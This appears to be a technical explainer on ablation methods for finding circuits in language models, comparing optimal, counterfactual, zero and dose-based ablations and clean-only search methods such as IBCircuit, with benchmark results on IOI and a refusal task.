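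Using one constant for all positions removes information about position as well as about the prompt. In the experiments on single components, Li and Janson therefore trained a separate constant for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one more for all later positions. In the circuit experiments, the single constant still did less damage than methods that treat each position separately.

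They also use the same constant for all the ablated connections from a component. Using a separate constant for each connection would still carry no information about x, but it would add many more trainable parameters and might give the model extra computing capacity.

In a related experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson removed the subject of a sentence by replacing the embedding of every subject token with the same trained vector. The practical benefit was that the length of the name didn't matter. They trained the vector on 60 per cent of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The correct answer's average probability fell to 8.7 per cent, compared with 12.3 per cent when they added noise instead.

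They then restored clean activations at the final position, five attention layers at a time. The best group of layers recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, compared with 20.2 per cent in the noise experiment. In the middle layers, the average recovery was 1.7 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent. The higher peak is partly due to the training, which chose the vector to make the restored run as accurate as possible. The lower values in the middle layers are better evidence that the method separates important layers from unimportant ones.

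### Objections to a trained constant

A constant trained on a subtask can supply facts that are true of the whole subtask. In the classifier above, 2.14 encodes the fact that x is much more common than x′. In every IOI prompt, the correct next word is a name, so a constant can help the model produce one. A component that only signals that a name comes next may then have almost no gap. Mean ablation has the same limitation. Adding prompts where the next word isn't a name could reveal the component's role, but the new set of prompts would need a new constant.

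Another objection is that the model may never produce the constant on any real input. Mueller and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer counterfactual activations. Li and Janson reply that almost any replacement puts the network in an unnatural state. One neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the others in its layer, so changing it alone creates an unnatural combination, even if the new value comes from a real prompt. An ordinary activation can also greatly harm the model's performance, for example by making it treat x as x′.

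This weakens the case for using real activations, but it doesn't show that an unnatural constant is harmless. Training selects the constant for its effect on the output, and the constant could produce that effect through a mechanism the model never otherwise uses. A researcher can partly check for this by comparing the constant with the component's usual range of values.

A model could learn to treat a particular value as neutral. Some networks are trained with dropout, which sets random components to zero, so later components learn to treat zero as "no information". Zero ablation would then accurately measure the effect of deleting a component. However, retraining a model this way changes the model that the researcher set out to explain. Li and Janson expect that dropout would also spread each computation over more components, making the model harder to interpret.

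The most important objection is that optimal and counterfactual ablation measure different things. Optimal ablation measures how much the prediction depends on any information the component carries about the particular prompt, while counterfactual ablation measures how much it depends on the difference between two prompts. Suppose a head tracks the object in an IOI sentence and slightly changes the probability that the next word is "the" instead of a name. Optimal ablation counts this effect because the KL divergence covers every possible next token. Counterfactual ablation with a counterpart that changes only the names largely excludes it, which is usually what someone studying how the model chooses between Alice and Bob would want.

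### The benchmark comparison

Mueller and colleagues compared mean, counterfactual and optimal ablation in their benchmark, using edge attribution patching to find the circuits. Their main score is the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, so lower is better.

| Test | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 | lower |
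| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | lower |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 | lower |
| Known circuit | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 | higher |

Counterfactual ablation does better in the first three rows, and by a wide margin on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues expected this result because the benchmark also uses counterfactual ablation to test the finished circuits, so the search and the test rely on the same difference between prompts. The lead also isn't uniform. On the benchmark's private multiple-choice prompts, optimal ablation scored 0.11 and counterfactual ablation 0.12.

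The last row avoids the problem because it comes from a small transformer that the researchers trained to carry out IOI with a known circuit. They could therefore check directly whether each method ranked the true connections above the others. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counterfactual ablation scored lowest of the three, though the differences are small and come from a single six-layer model. A more accurate approximation with counterfactual activations reached 0.81, so how effects were estimated mattered at least as much as the choice of ablation.

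The benchmark also used a form of optimal ablation that takes less compute. Li and Janson train the constants together with the circuit to match the full model's predictions, whereas Mueller and colleagues trained them beforehand, for at most 1,000 steps, to improve the prediction of the task's answers. Mueller and colleagues then used the constants in place of counterpart activations in edge attribution patching, a linear approximation that ignores most of the nonlinear effects that the training took into account. The scores can help someone choose settings for edge attribution patching, but they are weak evidence about the method Li and Janson proposed.

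### Unpaired ablations as uncontrolled doses

Work from 2026 gives a reason to keep using pairs where they exist. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models that judge statements true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. For a neuron with activation a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner, they measure any replacement value v as a dose:

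$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{d},\qquad m=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2},\qquad d=a(x')-a(x)$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the partner's activation. The next table applies the formula to two invented pairs, one with neuron activations of 3 and 1 and the other with 2.2 and 1.8.

| Replacement | Dose, first pair | Dose, second pair |
|---|---|---|
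| The partner's activation | −1 | −1 |
| The midpoint of the pair | 0 | 0 |
| A dataset mean of 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Zero | −2 | −10 |

In the second pair, zero ablation moves the neuron 5.5 times as far as a full swap would, because the two activations are close together. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which prompt is drawn. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that in all these methods the data determines the dose, which differs for each pair.

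An ablation's dose affects what researchers infer about backup components. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. Of 81 later units that these neurons could influence, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the dose, at least for doses between −1 and 1. Weakening the main neurons' signal moved 52 of those 68 units towards supporting the verdict. Such a unit can look like a backup that switches on after an ablation, when it is only opposing the main neurons less. Two studies could therefore report different amounts of self-repair in the same model because their ablations delivered different doses.

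The formula applies to any constant, so the one used in optimal ablation would also give different pairs different doses, though Ahmad and colleagues did not test this. Their evidence comes mainly from true-or-false verdicts at a single token. They also tested IOI in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could examine followed the same pattern.

The midpoint is useful for tasks with two possible answers because it turns a pair of prompts with different answers into a neutral value for one neuron. It still requires an aligned pair, and averaging whole activation vectors could produce combinations that later components handle badly.

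Seth and colleagues found that the choice of ablation also matters when testing a finished circuit. They ran IOI on six models and scored each circuit twice, once with the activations outside it replaced by counterpart activations and once with them replaced by zeros. The circuit in Gemma-2-2B scored 1.00 with counterparts and 0.24 with zeros, while the circuit in Phi-2 scored 0.98 and 1.00. The counterpart scores alone would not show this difference between the two circuits.

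### Searching with clean prompts only

Some methods find circuits without inserting an activation from any second prompt. Seth and colleagues include two in CircuitKIT.

IBCircuit learns a mask that weakens each component by an adjustable amount. It minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IB}}$$

where the first term preserves performance on the task and the second, an information bottleneck, limits how much information the mask lets through. Components that the model can do without lose their weight. The ratio of α to β sets the balance between accuracy and a small circuit.

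Contextual decomposition splits every activation into a relevant part r and an irrelevant part i, then follows both parts through the network. A linear step W keeps them separate, because W(r + i) = Wr + Wi. Where the network multiplies two activations, the result is

$$(r_1+i_1)(r_2+i_2)=r_1r_2+r_1i_2+i_1r_2+i_1i_2$$

The two middle terms mix relevant and irrelevant parts, so the method needs a rule for dividing them, and the division is approximate. Finally, the method scores each component by how much relevant signal that component contributes to the prediction. It needs only forward runs of the model, not gradients.

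Seth and colleagues compared these methods with edge attribution patching, which uses paired prompts, on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Each circuit kept 70 per cent of the model's components.

| Method | Counterpart activations outside the circuit | Zeros outside the circuit | Known IOI heads recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
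| Contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

The last column covers each method's 15 highest-ranked components. For contextual decomposition, these were twelve MLP blocks and three attention heads, none of which belongs to the circuit Wang and colleagues found. The MLP blocks probably ranked highly because they do general work that every prompt needs. Comparing paired prompts cancels out much of this work, but a method that uses only the clean prompt can't subtract it. The full circuit from contextual decomposition still reproduced the behaviour well. It kept most of the model, so it could have included the heads that choose between the two names.

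CircuitKIT's refusal test, which used harmful and benign requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, ran both kinds of search on one dataset:

| | Paired search | Clean-only search |
|---|---|---|
| Method | edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | IBCircuit |
| Rows used, of 334 | 265 | 334 |
| Units scored | attention heads and MLP blocks | neurons |
| Main result | recovers 85% of the difference between harmful and benign requests | gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90, against 0.87 for the full model |
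| Running time | 4.5 minutes | 2.7 minutes |

The clean-only search was faster and lost no rows, but the table can't show which search found the better circuit, because the methods, units and measures all differ and Seth and colleagues ran each search only once. They also did not check whether the two searches found the same components.

The clean-only result is weaker evidence about refusal. If every clean prompt has the same correct answer, a circuit that always gives that answer will score well without distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones. The paired score depends directly on that distinction, but it doesn't show that the circuit can produce refusal alone. The paired circuit contributed to refusal in its normal surroundings, but when zeros replaced everything outside it, the score fell from 0.85 to −2.61 and the remaining model leaned towards complying with harmful requests.

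### Choosing a method

The choice between counterfactual ablation and an ablation that needs no paired prompt depends on whether the prompts match in length, whether a few tokens hold the relevant information, and what the researcher wants to know.

| Situation | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length, a few changed tokens, and the question is what the model loses without their information | counterfactual ablation with a neutral counterpart | the counterpart leaks part of the answer |
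| Equal length, a few changed tokens, and the question is which answer an activation favours | counterfactual ablation with an answer-flipping counterpart | the gap overstates the loss of information |
| Different lengths, but the relevant information reaches words that both prompts share | counterfactual ablation at the shared words only | the test misses earlier steps |
| Information spread over many words, or no sensible counterpart | optimal ablation | the constant supplies facts common to the subtask |
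| The question is whether a component tells the model anything useful about the prompt | optimal ablation | a backup hides the component's role |
| The question concerns something every prompt has in common | zero ablation, or optimal ablation on a broader set of prompts | zero disrupts later components |
| Only clean examples, and the aim is a first list of candidates | IBCircuit or contextual decomposition | the list mixes general and task-specific components |

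Optimal ablation suits the negative claims that Li and Janson want to make about general behaviours, such as the claim that a component plays no part in arithmetic. If one constant does as well as the component's real outputs over a broad range of calculations, the model isn't relying on how that component's output varies between them. A small performance gap under a single counterfactual map shows only that the model doesn't rely on the component for the difference between the paired prompts. With either method, researchers should also ablate the component together with its likely backups.

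Counterfactual and optimal ablation are both worth running when aligned pairs exist and the model is small enough. If a component has a large counterfactual gap and a small optimal one, its replacement value has probably spoofed the rest of the network, so the component's apparent importance needs another test. If the optimal gap is large and the counterfactual gap is small, the component probably supplies information that both prompts share. The researcher can then write a second counterpart that removes this information and see whether the counterfactual gap grows.
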